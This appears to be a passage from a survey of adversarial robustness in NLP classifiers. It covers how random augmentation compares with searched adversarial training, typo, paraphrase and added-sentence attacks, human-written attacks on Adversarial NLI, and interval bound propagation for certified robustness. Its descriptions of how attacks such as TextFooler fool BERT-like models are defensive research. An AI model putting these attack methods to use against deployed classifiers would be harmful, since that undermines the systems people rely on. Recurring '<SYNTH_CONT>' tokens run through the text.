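None of these methods lowered ordinary accuracy by more than half a point. Training on twelve random copies worked about as well as training on one searched copy on SST-2 and BoolQ. On IMDB, it did nearly 6 points better and took a fifth of the training time. Ivgi and Berant conclude that the common practice of attacking a model once and then retraining it is misguided.

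A single searched copy of each text, though, gave higher robust accuracy than a single random copy, with 54.3% against 50.3% on IMDB and 62.3% against 52.2% on BoolQ. Random augmentation's advantage came from using more copies, and on IMDB the gains from adding copies shrank quickly. Robust accuracy there rose from 50.3% with one random copy to 57.0% with four and 60.9% with eight, then stayed about level with twelve.

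### How much of the gain random copies recovered

Online search is the closest of the four methods to true worst-case training, so it is a rough standard for judging the others. Dividing the gain from twelve random copies by the gain from online search estimates how much of the benefit of worst-case training the random copies provided.

| | SST-2 | BoolQ | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain from 12 random copies (points) | 3.7 | 13.0 | 18.9 |
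| Gain from online search (points) | 4.8 | 18.7 | 37.7 |
| Share recovered | 77% | 70% | 50% |
| Estimated texts in the attack space | 28 | $4 \times 10^{25}$ | $2 \times 10^{64}$ |

The share falls as the attack space grows. These sizes appear to count every combination of substitutions. The rule that an attacker may change only 10% of the words would reduce the IMDB space to very roughly $10^{37}$ texts and leave seven or eight versions of an average nine-word SST-2 passage. Twelve random draws would include most of those versions, so on very short texts random augmentation comes close to training on the whole attack space.

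On IMDB and BoolQ, twelve copies recovered at least half of the gain, even though they are a negligible fraction of the possible texts. This is likely because much of the damage is the sum of the separate effects of each replaced word. An average IMDB review allows about 350 different single-word replacements, and twelve copies with up to 25 changed words each can contain as many as 300 replacements, some of them repeated. The rest of the damage may come from particular combinations of replacements.

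Three datasets are too few to establish the trend. The tasks differ in more than text length, and one of them used a different model. On SST-2, online search improved the result by less than 5 points in total, and results varied by about half a point between training runs. The online-search results for BoolQ and IMDB each come from a single run.

Testing only with random substitutions would have hidden the gap between the online methods. On IMDB, the classifier trained on the worst of 1,000 random copies and the one trained on searched copies both scored 87.0% when the attacker drew up to 2,000 random texts per review. Against best-first search, the classifier trained on random copies scored 68.5%, and the one trained on searched copies scored 79.0%.

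In the same tests, the worst-of-1,000 method worked much better when it kept making new copies during training. Ivgi and Berant also used it offline, attacking a finished model once and then retraining. Against best-first search on IMDB, the offline classifier scored 52.9%, only 3 points above ordinary training, while the online version scored 68.5%.

Offline training on examples generated by TextFooler helped mainly against TextFooler. It raised the IMDB score from 70.2% to 77.5% under TextFooler, but only from 49.9% to 52.5% under best-first search. Under random substitution, the score fell from 73.1% to 67.7%. A developer who trained and tested with TextFooler alone would have overestimated the benefit. By contrast, online best-first training gave the highest or joint-highest score under every attack tested, including a genetic algorithm not used in training.

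### Copies from outside the attacker's synonym list

Ivgi and Berant's random copies came from the same synonym dictionary that the attacker used and passed the same filter, an advantage that a developer can't count on. EDA takes its synonyms from WordNet, a general thesaurus, and doesn't check whether they fit the context. Only about a quarter of its copies replace words with synonyms, because it picks one of four operations for each copy. The recovered shares of 50% to 77% are therefore better read as what random copies can achieve when the developer knows which substitutions the attacker can make than as estimates for EDA.

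Few studies test EDA directly against a search-based attack. Robin Jia and colleagues compared random synonym copies with certified training in 2019, but their copies also came from the attacker's own list. Morris and colleagues plotted only EDA's effect on ordinary accuracy. *Enhancing Effectiveness and Robustness in a Low-Resource Regime via Decision-Boundary-aware Data Augmentation* (Jin, Lee and colleagues, 2024) includes a direct test. On SUBJ, a task of separating opinions from factual statements, its EDA-trained classifier kept 22% accuracy under TextFooler and 30% under PWWS, another greedy synonym attack. On IMDB, accuracy fell to 0% under both attacks.

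A score of 0% means that EDA protected none of the IMDB reviews in the test, regardless of what an unaugmented model would have scored. EDA failed even against PWWS, which also takes its replacements from WordNet. However, these attacks can change far more words than Ivgi and Berant allowed, and EDA might do better under a tighter limit.

There is better evidence on two other kinds of ready-made augmentation, back-translation and SSMBA. SSMBA corrupts some words and has a language model fill them in again. *Towards Improving Adversarial Training of NLP Models* (Yoo and Qi, 2021) compares both with its own adversarial training method, A2T, which adds examples with searched synonym substitutions. All three methods added about the same number of examples. The table shows the success rate of the A2T attack against BERT on film reviews (IMDB and the shorter MR), business reviews (Yelp), and judging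 whether one sentence follows from another (SNLI).

| Training | IMDB | MR | Yelp | SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 42.9% | 20.9% | 25.4% | 53.3% |
| Back-translation | 33.1% | 19.2% | 24.0% | 48.3% |
| SSMBA | 29.5% | 21.1% | 23.3% | 51.0% |
| A2T | 12.7% | 13.2% | 11.5% | 15.6% |

On IMDB, back-translation reduced the attack's success rate about a third as much as A2T did, and SSMBA a little under half as much. On the other three tasks, neither achieved more than about a fifth of A2T's reduction, and SSMBA slightly raised the success rate on MR. The comparison favours A2T, which trains against the attack used in the test. Even so, ready-made augmentation helped much less than training on copies with random substitutions from the attacker's own list.

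In *Searching for an Effective Defender*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2021) measured how much protection defences lose when they lack the attacker's synonym list. They trained three published synonym-based defences on AG News, a set of short news articles, once with the attacker's list and once with a list built from different word vectors. Of the three, SAFER averages its predictions over random substitutions, while DNE and ASCC train on blends of the vectors of a word and its synonyms. Ordinary BERT scored 19.1% under the TextFooler attack.

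| Defence | Accuracy under TextFooler, attacker's list | Accuracy under TextFooler, different list |
|---|---|---|
| SAFER | 46.6% | 31.8% |
| DNE | 44.9% | 28.7% |
| ASCC | 39.0% | 28.2% |

In every case, switching lists removed more than half of the gain over ordinary BERT, even though the lists overlapped. About 70% of the words in the defender's list also appeared in the attacker's, and for those words the attacker's list included 73% of the defender's synonyms. These defences do more than add copies with random word substitutions, so the loss for plain augmentation could be larger or smaller.

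The word list may matter so much because the attacker's replacement words are often rare in the training data. Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021), in *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, counted how often TextFooler's replacement words occurred in the AG News training data. The median was 18 occurrences, against 736 for the words they replaced. On Yelp, the medians were 19 and 4,240. A classifier has little chance to learn how such rare words relate to the label. Training copies made with the attacker's list add many more examples of them, while copies made with a different list may leave them just as rare.

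### Cheaper searches and fresh attacks

The main argument for random copies is that they take little compute to make, so a faster search would weaken it. Yoo and Qi's A2T speeds up the search in two ways. It ranks all the words from one gradient computation, whereas TextFooler deletes them one at a time and queries the model after each deletion. It also checks sentence similarity with a smaller model. Attacking 1,000 IMDB reviews took 5,988 seconds with A2T and 17,268 with TextFooler.

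A2T also searches less often, generating new examples before each pass through the training data instead of at every step. It stops once they equal 20% of the training set. In a test on IMDB, generating more than that did not make the classifier more robust. This schedule is between offline and online training because the examples are updated as the model changes, but only between passes.

Yoo and Qi tested the A2T-trained classifier on old attacks, using texts from the test data that had fooled ordinary BERT. They also ran each attack afresh against the A2T-trained classifier. The results of the two tests differ widely, and the table shows those for TextFooler.

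| | IMDB | MR | Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old TextFooler examples that the A2T model classified correctly | 94.0% | 57.6% | 87.2% |
| Success of a fresh attack on ordinary BERT | 85.0% | 91.6% | 55.9% |
| Success of a fresh attack on the A2T model | 66.0% | 90.6% | 57.9% |

On Yelp, the A2T model correctly classified 87% of the old examples, yet a fresh TextFooler attack succeeded slightly more often against it than against ordinary BERT. Adversarial training had changed which texts fooled the model without making such texts harder to find. On IMDB, the model did become more robust, but by far less than its 94% score on the old examples suggests. A2T did better against PSO, an attack that uses a different search method and a different source of substitute words. PSO's success rate on IMDB fell from 43.8% to 16.5%.

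Results for offline search are also mixed. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (2020) reports that adding 7,382 TextFooler examples to the original MR reviews used to train BERT did not significantly change its robustness to new attacks. Hauser and colleagues gathered far more examples, about 103,000 on AG News and 179,000 on Yelp. TextFooler's success rate fell from 85.0% to 56.2% on AG News but rose from 90.5% to 95.1% on Yelp. They suspect that Yelp reviews are so easy to attack that the resulting examples contain few changes and make weak training data.

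Searching for word substitutions during training can also reduce accuracy on unattacked text. Morris and colleagues trained a small recurrent network on 3,000 SST-2 examples, periodically replacing them with new TextFooler examples. Accuracy under TextFooler rose from 2.2% to 29.6%, but accuracy on unattacked text fell from 77.3% to 61.9%. It may have fallen because the attacked texts replaced the originals. Studies by Ivgi and Berant and by Yoo and Qi kept the originals in the training data and reported little or no loss of accuracy with synonym substitutions.

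### The defence benchmarks of 2021 and 2025

Papers use different attack spaces, budgets and models, so their results are hard to compare. Li and colleagues tested eleven defences against the same three attacks. The attacker could change up to 30% of the words in a news article or 10% in an IMDB review, choosing from at most 50 synonyms per word. The maximum number of queries was 50 times the length of the text.

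Li and colleagues tested searched offline augmentation but not random augmentation. The searched examples doubled BERT's accuracy under TextFooler on AG News, from 19.1% to 38.6%, and nearly doubled it on IMDB, from 10.3% to 19.0%. Under BERT-Attack, which uses a language model to generate replacements, accuracy on IMDB rose only from 5.8% to 7.4%. They note that these gains also depended on knowing the attack algorithm in advance.

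FreeLB++, Li and colleagues' variant of an earlier form of adversarial training, was the best method in most of their tests. It shifts the vectors that represent words inside the model, following the gradient towards higher loss, instead of substituting the words themselves. The variant removes the limit on the size of the shift and uses more gradient steps. Under TextFooler, FreeLB++ scored 51.5% on AG News and 45.3% on IMDB, with slightly higher ordinary accuracy. Because it needs no synonym list, it avoids the problem of guessing the attacker's vocabulary, but an attacker still found a failing version of about half the texts.

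*Tougher Text, Smarter Models* (Wang and Lin, 2025) extended this kind of comparison to six datasets and newer models. It compared seven existing defences, none of which was data augmentation. Three of them, including the original FreeLB, trained on shifted word vectors and barely improved on ordinary training under TextFooler. With BERT on SST-2, these three scored 8.6% to 10.7%, against 6.6% for no defence. Wang and Lin did not test FreeLB++. TextFooler's default settings do not limit the number of changed words.

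Training-time temperature scaling did best and took much less compute. It divides the classifier's raw scores by a constant, here 10, before computing the loss. It scored 41.6% on the same test, and a variant that adjusts the constant for each text scored 43.3%. For the related RoBERTa model on SST-2, temperature scaling added about 10% to the training time, while training on shifted vectors took 2.6 to 6.3 times as long as ordinary training.

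This result needs an adaptive test before it can be relied on. TextFooler uses small changes in the classifier's scores to guide its search, and temperature scaling alters those scores. The defence may have removed texts that the classifier gets wrong, or only made them harder to find. Wang and Lin discuss this "illusion of robustness" in other models and expect temperature scaling to avoid it, but they ran both attacks with default settings and did not adapt them to the defence.

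### Whether the attacks keep the meaning

All these accuracy figures depend on the original labels still being correct for the altered texts. Hauser and colleagues argue that most of the altered texts don't keep their original meaning, so a classifier's errors on them are weak evidence about its robustness. They showed crowd workers 100 word replacements in context from each of four attacks, and asked whether each one preserved the meaning. Only 24% of TextFooler's replacements averaged above 5 on a seven-point scale, where 5 meant "somewhat agree". For the other three attacks, the share was 13% or less.

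An attack usually changes several words, and Hauser and colleagues call it valid only if every replacement passes. If each replacement has a 24% chance of passing, independently of the rest, an attack with two replacements is valid about 6% of the time, and one with three about 1.4% of the time. Based on how many words each attack changed, they estimate that about 4% of TextFooler's successes were valid, and about 1% for the weakest of the four attacks. They therefore claim that 96% to 99% of such attacks don't preserve the meaning.

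Two other papers support the objection by placing stricter constraints on the attacks. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* required altered text to be more similar to the original, which cut TextFooler's success rate from 85–95% to 5–15%. In *Distinguishing Non-natural from Natural Adversarial Samples for More Robust Pre-trained Language Model*, Wang, Bao and colleagues (2022) trained a detector to recognise altered text and required attacks to get past it. On IMDB, this cut TextFooler's success rate against BERT from 86.6% to a still substantial 40.4%.

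Ivgi and Berant partly answered this question for their own, stricter filter with a user study. They asked 25 graduate students in language processing to label original texts, randomly altered texts and texts altered by best-first search. Two students labelled each text, and no student saw more than one version of the same example.

| Share labelled correctly by people | Original | Random changes | Searched changes |
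|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 97.0% | 96.0% | 94.4% |
| BoolQ | 89.0% | 91.5% | 83.5% |
| IMDB | 98.0% | 98.0% | 96.0% |

The search found some texts that misled people, most clearly in BoolQ, where human accuracy fell by 5.5 points. But ordinary classifiers lost far more accuracy in the same attack space, falling from 84.5% to 50.0% on BoolQ and from 93.4% to 41.2% on IMDB. The human study was small, with only 50 IMDB reviews, but invalid examples would have to be much more common than it suggests to explain the classifiers' losses.

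Participants in the two human studies also answered different questions. Replacing "superb" with "decent" changes what a review means, as a crowd worker might reasonably say, but the review is still positive, and robust accuracy requires only that the label stay the same. Hauser and colleagues' figures are strong evidence that the older attacks produce poor paraphrases, but weaker evidence that those attacks change the correct label.

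They also tested their own defence under several levels of strictness, which gives another way to examine the objection. During training, the method uses gradients to find the 40% of words that matter most to the classifier, then replaces them with random words from the vectors that TextFooler uses, favouring less similar ones. This is a little more targeted than plain random augmentation, but it does not search for a text that the classifier gets wrong. Training on AG News took five and a half hours, compared with 19 minutes for ordinary training and 160 hours for adversarial training that generates attacks as it runs.

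| TextFooler's constraints | AG News, ordinary | AG News, augmented | Yelp, ordinary | Yelp, augmented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 85.0% | 52.4% | 90.5% | 29.8% |
| Each version compared with the original text | 25.0% | 16.1% | 49.2% | 13.7% |
| Strictest limits on similarity | 7.5% | 4.5% | 11.1% | 2.9% |

The original TextFooler compares each new version of a text with the previous version, so small changes can add up to a large one. Comparing every version with the original text instead made the attack much less successful, even without a defence. Augmentation then cut the remaining success by about the same proportion at every level of strictness, 35% to 40% on AG News and 67% to 74% on Yelp. However, the developer knew the attacker's word list, as in Ivgi and Berant's experiments, and here also knew the similarity threshold for single words.

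The researchers compared augmentation with adversarial training, which held the original TextFooler to a lower success rate on AG News, 34.5%. On Yelp, adversarial training did worse than augmentation, with an attack success rate of 59.5%, but the researchers stopped that training early to save computing time.

Hauser and colleagues then added a second step, which classifies eight randomly altered copies of each input and adds up the scores. Together the two steps brought the success rate of every attack in their main test below 5%. That test was static, meaning that they ran the attacks on the classifier without the second step and then checked how many of the resulting texts still fooled the complete system. They acknowledge that a real attacker would query the complete system, and they expect it to remain hard to attack, but they did not test this.

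## Whether the gains carry over to typos, paraphrases and human attackers

In Li and colleagues' tests, synonym-based defences lost more than half their benefit when the attacker took synonyms from a different list. Attacks that misspell words, restructure sentences or add new ones differ even more from what the model saw in training. Since 2017, when researchers have trained models on one kind of change and tested them on another, most of the gain has usually disappeared.

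### Added sentences

Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, attacked models that answer questions about a Wikipedia paragraph. Their attack adds a sentence that looks relevant but doesn't answer the question. If the question asks which city Tesla moved to in 1880, the added sentence might say that Tadakatsu moved to Chicago in 1881. A program writes this sentence by changing names, numbers and adjectives in the question and inserting a fake answer of the right type. Crowd workers correct the grammar, and the attack uses whichever of up to five versions lowers the model's score the most. Across sixteen models, the average F1 score, which measures the overlap between the model's answer and the correct one, fell from 75.4 to 36.4 out of 100.

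They then retrained one model, BiDAF, on the original data plus one such sentence for every training example. The program wrote these sentences without running the model or using human corrections, so the augmentation took little compute or labor. It was also designed with full knowledge of the attack. Finally, they changed the attack to put the sentence at the start of the paragraph instead of the end, and to use a different set of fake answers.

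| Test (F1 score) | Original training | With added sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered paragraphs | 75.8 | 75.1 |
| Attack matching the training data | 34.8 | 70.4 |
| Attack with moved sentence and new fake answers | 34.3 | 39.2 |

Augmentation recovered 87% of the lost score under the original attack and 12% under the changed one. Jia and Liang suspect that the model had learned to ignore the last sentence and to reject the usual fake answers. Either habit would have worked on every altered training example. The changed attack used a different sentence position and different fake answers at the same time, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

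More varied training sentences might prevent such shortcuts. *Robust Reading Comprehension with Linguistic Constraints via Posterior Regularization* (2019) describes AddSentDiverse, a later version of the attack that generates more diverse sentences for this reason. But the developer still has to guess which features an attacker might vary.

### Random typos

Belinkov and Bisk (2017), in *Synthetic and Natural Noise Both Break Neural Machine Translation*, compared several kinds of typo. They trained models to translate talks into English from French, German and Czech. Instead of adding noisy copies to the training text, they replaced it with a noisy version, made once before training. The typos were of four main kinds:

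- swapped letters: one pair of neighbouring letters in each word of four or more letters, leaving the first and last in place;
- scrambled words: all the letters of every word in random order;
- keyboard typos: one letter in each word replaced by a neighbouring key;
- natural errors: mistakes that people really made, which for French came from Wikipedia's edit history and replaced about 40% of the words.

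The table shows BLEU scores for French, which measure from 0 to 100 how closely a translation matches a human one. Bold marks the kinds of typo the model trained on.

| Training text | Clean | Swapped | Scrambled | Keyboard | Natural |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 42.5 | 10.5 | 1.7 | 8.3 | 17.4 |
| Swapped | 39.0 | **42.6** | 2.7 | 4.9 | 16.4 |
| Scrambled | 39.5 | 39.5 | **39.7** | 3.1 | 16.6 |
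| Keyboard | 38.5 | 10.6 | 1.1 | **38.9** | 16.9 |
| Natural | 28.8 | 12.5 | 1.0 | 6.6 | **36.0** |
| Scrambled and keyboard | 39.2 | 38.9 | **39.1** | **38.2** | 18.7 |
| Scrambled, keyboard and natural | 37.0 | 36.9 | **36.6** | **35.3** | **31.8** |

Training on one kind of typo removed most of the damage from that kind but little of the damage from others. The model trained on keyboard typos scored 38.9 on them but 10.6 on swapped letters, where the model trained on clean text scored almost the same. Some scores fell; for example, training on scrambled words cut the score on keyboard typos from 8.3 to 3.1.

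The only clear case of transfer was that training on scrambled words also helped with swapped letters. Swapping two letters is one way to scramble a word, so the training distribution already covered it. Training on swaps didn't help with full scrambles, which change a word much more than a single swap does.

None of the models trained only on synthetic typos coped well with natural errors. Belinkov and Bisk examined about 40 natural errors in German and found that 34% reflected how words sound and 32% were missing letters. Their synthetic typos didn't directly cover either kind. Training on natural errors worked much better, but the training and test errors came from the same list. That list held an average of 2.7 errors per French word, so the model had probably seen many of the test misspellings in training.

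*Training on Synthetic Noise Improves Robustness to Natural Noise in Machine Translation* (2019) later reported a better result on the same translation benchmark. It used a transformer, a newer type of network, and added synthetic noise only to the training data. Training on this noise significantly improved translation of texts with many natural misspellings. Synthetic typos can therefore help with real ones, though perhaps only if the mix of synthetic typos is close enough to the mistakes people make.

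### Searched typos

These translation experiments measured average performance, since nobody chose the typos to cause errors. In *Robust Encodings*, Jones, Jia and colleagues (2020) tested augmentation against an attacker who searches for harmful typos. In each word, the attacker may insert, delete or replace one letter, or swap two neighbouring letters, but must keep the first and last letters. Under these rules, even "the movie was miserable" has about 432 million variants, and a passage from SST-2 has $10^{97}$ on average.

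To test augmentation, they added four copies of each example, with random typos of the kind the attacker could use, and trained BERT on the enlarged data. They compared this with a typo corrector and with their own defence, which replaces words with codes before classification. The attack changed one word at a time and kept the five most promising texts at each step. The table shows averages over six language tasks.

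| Defence | Accuracy without typos | Accuracy under the search | Exact robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.2% | 6.6% | at most 6.6% |
| Four random copies | 83.1% | 12.2% | at most 12.2% |
| Typo corrector | 78.2% | 35.3% | at most 35.3% |
| Word codes | 76.1% | 73.4% | 71.3% |

Augmentation recovered only 5.6 of the roughly 80 points that the attack removed, although the training typos were of the right kind. On one task, judging whether two sentences are paraphrases, augmentation lowered accuracy under attack from 10.0% to 1.0%. Random synonym copies recovered far more in Ivgi and Berant's experiments, but their attacker could change only about a tenth of the words. Here the attacker could change every word, and four copies per example cover very few of the possible combinations. Training on the right kind of change is therefore not enough when an attacker can combine many small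 changes.

The word codes instead remove most of the attacker's choices before the classifier runs. Jones and colleagues grouped the 100,000 most frequent English words, tending to put words together if typos could turn them into the same string. "At" and "aunt", for example, can both become "aut". Every word in a group gets the same code, and a misspelling gets the code of the most frequent word it could have come from. The classifier trains on these codes and never receives the original spelling.

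For 66% of SST-2 passages, every allowed combination of typos produces the same sequence of codes, so no allowed typo can change the output. Most of the other passages have only a few possible sequences, so one can run the classifier on all of them and compute the exact robust accuracy, not just an upper bound.

This protection lowers accuracy on text without typos by about 10 points, because the model can't distinguish words that share a code. It also covers only the typos the groups were built for. Jones and colleagues expect the method to extend to synonyms but consider added sentences and rearranged syntax harder to handle. Unlike augmentation, the protection holds for every typo in the stated attack space, whatever search the attacker uses.

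### Fixed rules and paraphrases

Augmentation has done much better against attackers with only a few possible changes. In *Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Rules for Debugging NLP Models*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018) looked for simple replacement rules that keep a text's meaning but cause errors. Their program paraphrased sentences by back-translation, kept the versions that changed the model's answer, and turned them into general rules, such as replacing "movie" with "film" or "color" with "colour". People trained in machine learning or language processing then rejected rules that changed the meaning.

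Ribeiro and colleagues applied the accepted rules to the training data and retrained the models. They then tested the retrained models by applying the same rules to validation examples that the original model had classified correctly. With four rules for questions about images, the error rate fell from 12.6% to 1.4%. With sixteen rules for film reviews, it fell from 12.6% to 3.4%. Ordinary accuracy moved up or down by about a percentage point, no more than they would expect from retraining alone.

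A short calculation helps explain why augmentation works well here. Suppose an attacker can choose among $k$ variants of a text, with losses $\ell_1, \dots, \ell_k$, none of them negative. The largest loss can't exceed their sum, so

$$\max_j \ell_j \;\le\; \sum_{j=1}^{k} \ell_j \;=\; k \times \text{average loss}.$$

If each text has four variants and a model gets 1% of all variants wrong, at most 4% of texts have a variant it gets wrong, so lowering the average error rate also limits the worst case. With a million variants per text, a model with the same 1% error rate could get thousands of variants of every text wrong.

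Fixed rules also fill specific gaps in the training data. For instance, the image-question model had never trained on questions beginning with "which", so it often failed when a rule replaced "what" with "which". Applying the rule to the training data adds many such questions.

Paraphrases that restructure a whole sentence give the attacker more freedom. In *Adversarial Example Generation with Syntactically Controlled Paraphrase Networks* (2018), Iyyer, Wieting and colleagues trained a network to rewrite a sentence to fit a given grammatical template. They tested models on SST, a film-review task, and SICK, which involves judging how the meanings of two short sentences are related. They made ten paraphrases of each test sentence and counted the example as broken if the model was right on the original but wrong on at least one paraphrase. They then added paraphrases built from the same templates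 to the training data. For comparison, they repeated the experiment with ten back-translations per sentence.

| Paraphrases in training and test | Task | Broken before | Broken after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical templates | SST | 41.8% | 31.4% |
| Grammatical templates | SICK | 33.8% | 19.8% |
| Back-translation | SST | 20.2% | 20.0% |
| Back-translation | SICK | 20.4% | 11.2% |

Training on template paraphrases cut the share of examples on which a paraphrase fooled the model by a quarter on SST and by two fifths on SICK, much less than Ribeiro and colleagues achieved with fixed rules. One likely reason is that a template fixes only the outline of a sentence, so the wording still varies between paraphrases. Crowd workers also agreed with the original label for only about 77% of the template paraphrases that fooled the model, so some of the failures came from faulty paraphrases rather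 than from the model. Iyyer and colleagues point out that their result shows robustness only to the templates they used.

Such paraphrases may also do more harm to larger models. Iyyer and colleagues used a small recurrent network and saw no loss of ordinary accuracy. In *Finding a Needle in the Adversarial Haystack*, Kassem and Saad (2024) added template paraphrases to the training data of five larger models, including BERT, and ordinary accuracy fell in 19 of 23 comparisons. In a few cases it collapsed, once from 93.7% to 49.9% on a task with two labels, which suggests that training had failed. Their own method trains a paraphrasing model to lower the classifier's confidence while preserving meaning. Adding these paraphrases to the training data raised ordinary accuracy in 19 of the 23 comparisons.

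People paraphrase differently from these programs. Ribeiro and colleagues asked crowd workers to reword texts so that the model failed, then compared their rewordings with paraphrases from their own program. The workers' versions differed from the original by an average of 18 characters for image questions and 43 for film reviews, while the program's differed by 6 and 9. In about a third of cases, either the worker or the program found a valid rewording that fooled the model, but not both. The retrained models were tested only against the fixed rules, so their low error rates don't indicate how well they would resist a person.

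### Human attackers

Sinha, Balashankar and colleagues (2023), in *Break it, Imitate it, Fix it*, tested whether several kinds of synthetic training data protect models against attacks written by people. Their main task was Adversarial NLI, where a model reads a passage and decides whether a second statement follows from it, contradicts it or does neither. Over three rounds, crowd workers wrote statements to fool a model, and between rounds researchers replaced it with a stronger one trained partly on the earlier attacks.

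Sinha and colleagues started with a large version of BERT trained on ordinary data and the first round of human attacks. They then trained it further on synthetic attacks derived from the first round and tested it on all three rounds. Two sets of synthetic attacks came from word-substitution programs, TextFooler and BERT-Attack, and a third from CT-GAN, a text-generating network.

They also built two generators that imitate the human attacks. Direct imitation trains the language model T5 to write a new attack from a passage and an intended label. Steered imitation adds a small classifier that steers each word choice towards text with the intended label, and its output largely recombines phrases from existing attacks. T5 performs about as well as BERT on these tasks, so any gain should come from the imitation rather than from a more capable model.

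| Synthetic attacks added | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.1% | 32.5% | 29.4% |
| TextFooler | 24.1% | 27.9% | 30.3% |
| BERT-Attack | 35.1% | 29.0% | 31.3% |
| CT-GAN | 26.8% | 29.5% | 29.5% |
| Direct imitation | 48.2% | 39.1% | 40.2% |
| Steered imitation | 50.1% | 43.4% | 39.9% |

Training on TextFooler examples cut accuracy on first-round attacks by 20 points and made little difference in the third round. Both kinds of imitation improved accuracy in every round, by up to 11 points on rounds the model had not seen. Imitating human attacks seems to have been important, since the same generators did much worse when they imitated ordinary training data. The final accuracies are still low. On the later rounds, the best model scored only 7 to 10 points above the roughly 33% expected from random guessing among three labels.

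Results were weaker on a second task, detecting hate speech. Sinha and colleagues measured AUC, the probability that the classifier ranks a random hateful post above a random harmless one. Steered imitation raised AUC from 0.76 to 0.83 on the round it imitated, but only from 0.78 to 0.80 and from 0.77 to 0.79 on the two later rounds. These later gains are about the size of the standard error. Neither direct imitation nor the word-substitution programs helped on the later rounds.

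The usual ways of judging synthetic attacks did not predict which ones would help. On Adversarial NLI, direct imitation helped and TextFooler did not, even though TextFooler's examples fooled the tested classifiers at least 94% of the time, more often than either kind of imitation. In samples of 100, 51% of TextFooler's examples had correct labels, against 39% of direct imitation's. TextFooler's were also closer to the second-round human attacks on an automatic measure. A developer would therefore need to test on real human attacks, kept out of training, to find out whether synthetic ones are useful.

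Even the later rounds were a static test for the retrained classifiers, because people had written those attacks against other models. Sinha and colleagues did not ask anyone to attack the retrained classifiers directly. The gains show that the benefit of imitating human attacks carried over to new human attacks of a similar kind, but people who could query the retrained classifiers might find other weaknesses. The extra training also lowered accuracy on the ordinary versions of the task.

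Sinha and colleagues also varied the number of human attacks used to train the direct-imitation generator, which wrote 10,000 examples each time. With 500 human attacks, the classifier's accuracy rose from 29.4% to 32.6% on the third round but fell from 32.5% to 30.8% on the second. With 1,024, it reached about 36% on both. The classifier had already trained on all 16,900 first-round attacks in every case, so these figures show only how few human attacks the generator needed. A developer with only 1,024 human attacks in total might see a different result.

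## Interval bounds that cover every word substitution

Jones and colleagues could prove robustness to typos because their word codes left few distinct inputs to check. Synonyms are harder to group. Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, considered giving one shared vector to all words connected by a chain of synonyms. They found that 19,122 of the 50,000 words in their vocabulary would end up in a single group, including "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible".

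They turned instead to interval bound propagation (IBP), a method from research on image classifiers. It calculates an upper bound on the loss across all combinations of allowed substitutions without trying each one. If the bound is low enough, no attack limited to those substitutions can change the predicted label.

### From synonyms to a bound on the loss

A classifier represents each word by a vector, which is a list of numbers. For each position in the text, IBP takes the vectors of all the allowed words, including the original, and records the lowest and highest value of each coordinate. If $S_i$ is the set of words allowed at position $i$, and $\phi(w)_j$ is coordinate $j$ of the vector for word $w$, the limits are

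$$\text{low}_{ij} = \min_{w \in S_i} \phi(w)_j, \qquad \text{high}_{ij} = \max_{w \in S_i} \phi(w)_j.$$

These limits form a box that contains every allowed vector, as well as many points that belong to no word. The program then goes through the network layer by layer and works out how low and how high each value can go, given the limits on its inputs:

- Weighted sum: for the highest value, use the upper limits of inputs with positive weights and the lower limits of inputs with negative weights. For the lowest value, do the reverse.
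- Increasing function, such as a sigmoid: apply it to both limits.
- Product of two inputs: multiply the limits in all four combinations and keep the smallest and largest results.
- Softmax, which turns scores into shares that add up to one: a share is highest when its own score is at its upper limit and all the other scores are at their lower limits.

Jia and colleagues worked out the last two rules for text models, because recurrent networks and attention layers need them.

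For example, suppose the review is "great film", an attacker may change "great" to "fine" or "superb" and "film" to "movie", and the vectors have two coordinates.

| Word | First coordinate | Second coordinate |
|---|---|---|
| great | 3 | 1 |
| fine | 2 | 0.5 |
| superb | 4 | 2 |
| film | 1 | 1 |
| movie | 0.5 | 1 |

The classifier has a single layer. It subtracts each word's second coordinate from its first, sums the results and adds 1. It labels a review positive if the total is above zero. The review "great film" scores $(3-1) + (1-1) + 1 = 3$.

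For the first word, the box runs from 2 to 4 in the first coordinate and from 0.5 to 2 in the second. For the second word, it runs from 0.5 to 1 in the first coordinate, and the second is always 1. The lowest possible score pairs the lowest first coordinates with the highest second coordinates:

$$(2 - 2) + (0.5 - 1) + 1 = 0.5.$$

This is above zero, so IBP certifies all six versions of the review as positive. The usual logistic loss, $\log(1 + e^{-\text{score}})$, is 0.05 on the original text and can't exceed 0.47 on any of the six versions.

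IBP's lower bound of 0.5 is conservative, since the lowest score among the six real texts is 2, for "fine movie". IBP gets 0.5 by combining the first coordinate of "fine" with the second coordinate of "superb". If the classifier didn't add 1 at the end, every real text would still score at least 1, but the lower bound would fall to −0.5 and IBP could not certify the review. IBP's failure to certify a review therefore doesn't prove that any real text is misclassified.

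### Training on the bound

Certified training minimises a mix of the ordinary loss and the bound:

$$\min_\theta \sum_{(x,y)} \Big[(1-\kappa)\,\ell\big(f_\theta(x), y\big) + \kappa\,\bar{\ell}_\theta(x,y)\Big].$$

Here $\bar{\ell}_\theta(x,y)$ is the upper limit on the loss, and $\kappa$, between 0 and 1, sets its weight. Jia and colleagues used $\kappa = 0.8$ for IMDB reviews. In the example, the objective would be $0.2 \times 0.05 + 0.8 \times 0.47 \approx 0.39$, and nearly all of it would come from the bound.

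The worst-case loss lies between what a search can find and what IBP calculates:

$$\text{loss on the worst text a search finds} \;\le\; \max_{x' \in S(x)} \ell\big(f_\theta(x'), y\big) \;\le\; \bar{\ell}_\theta(x,y).$$

Adversarial training lowers the left-hand side, but the search may have missed worse texts. Certified training instead lowers the right-hand side, which the maximum cannot exceed.

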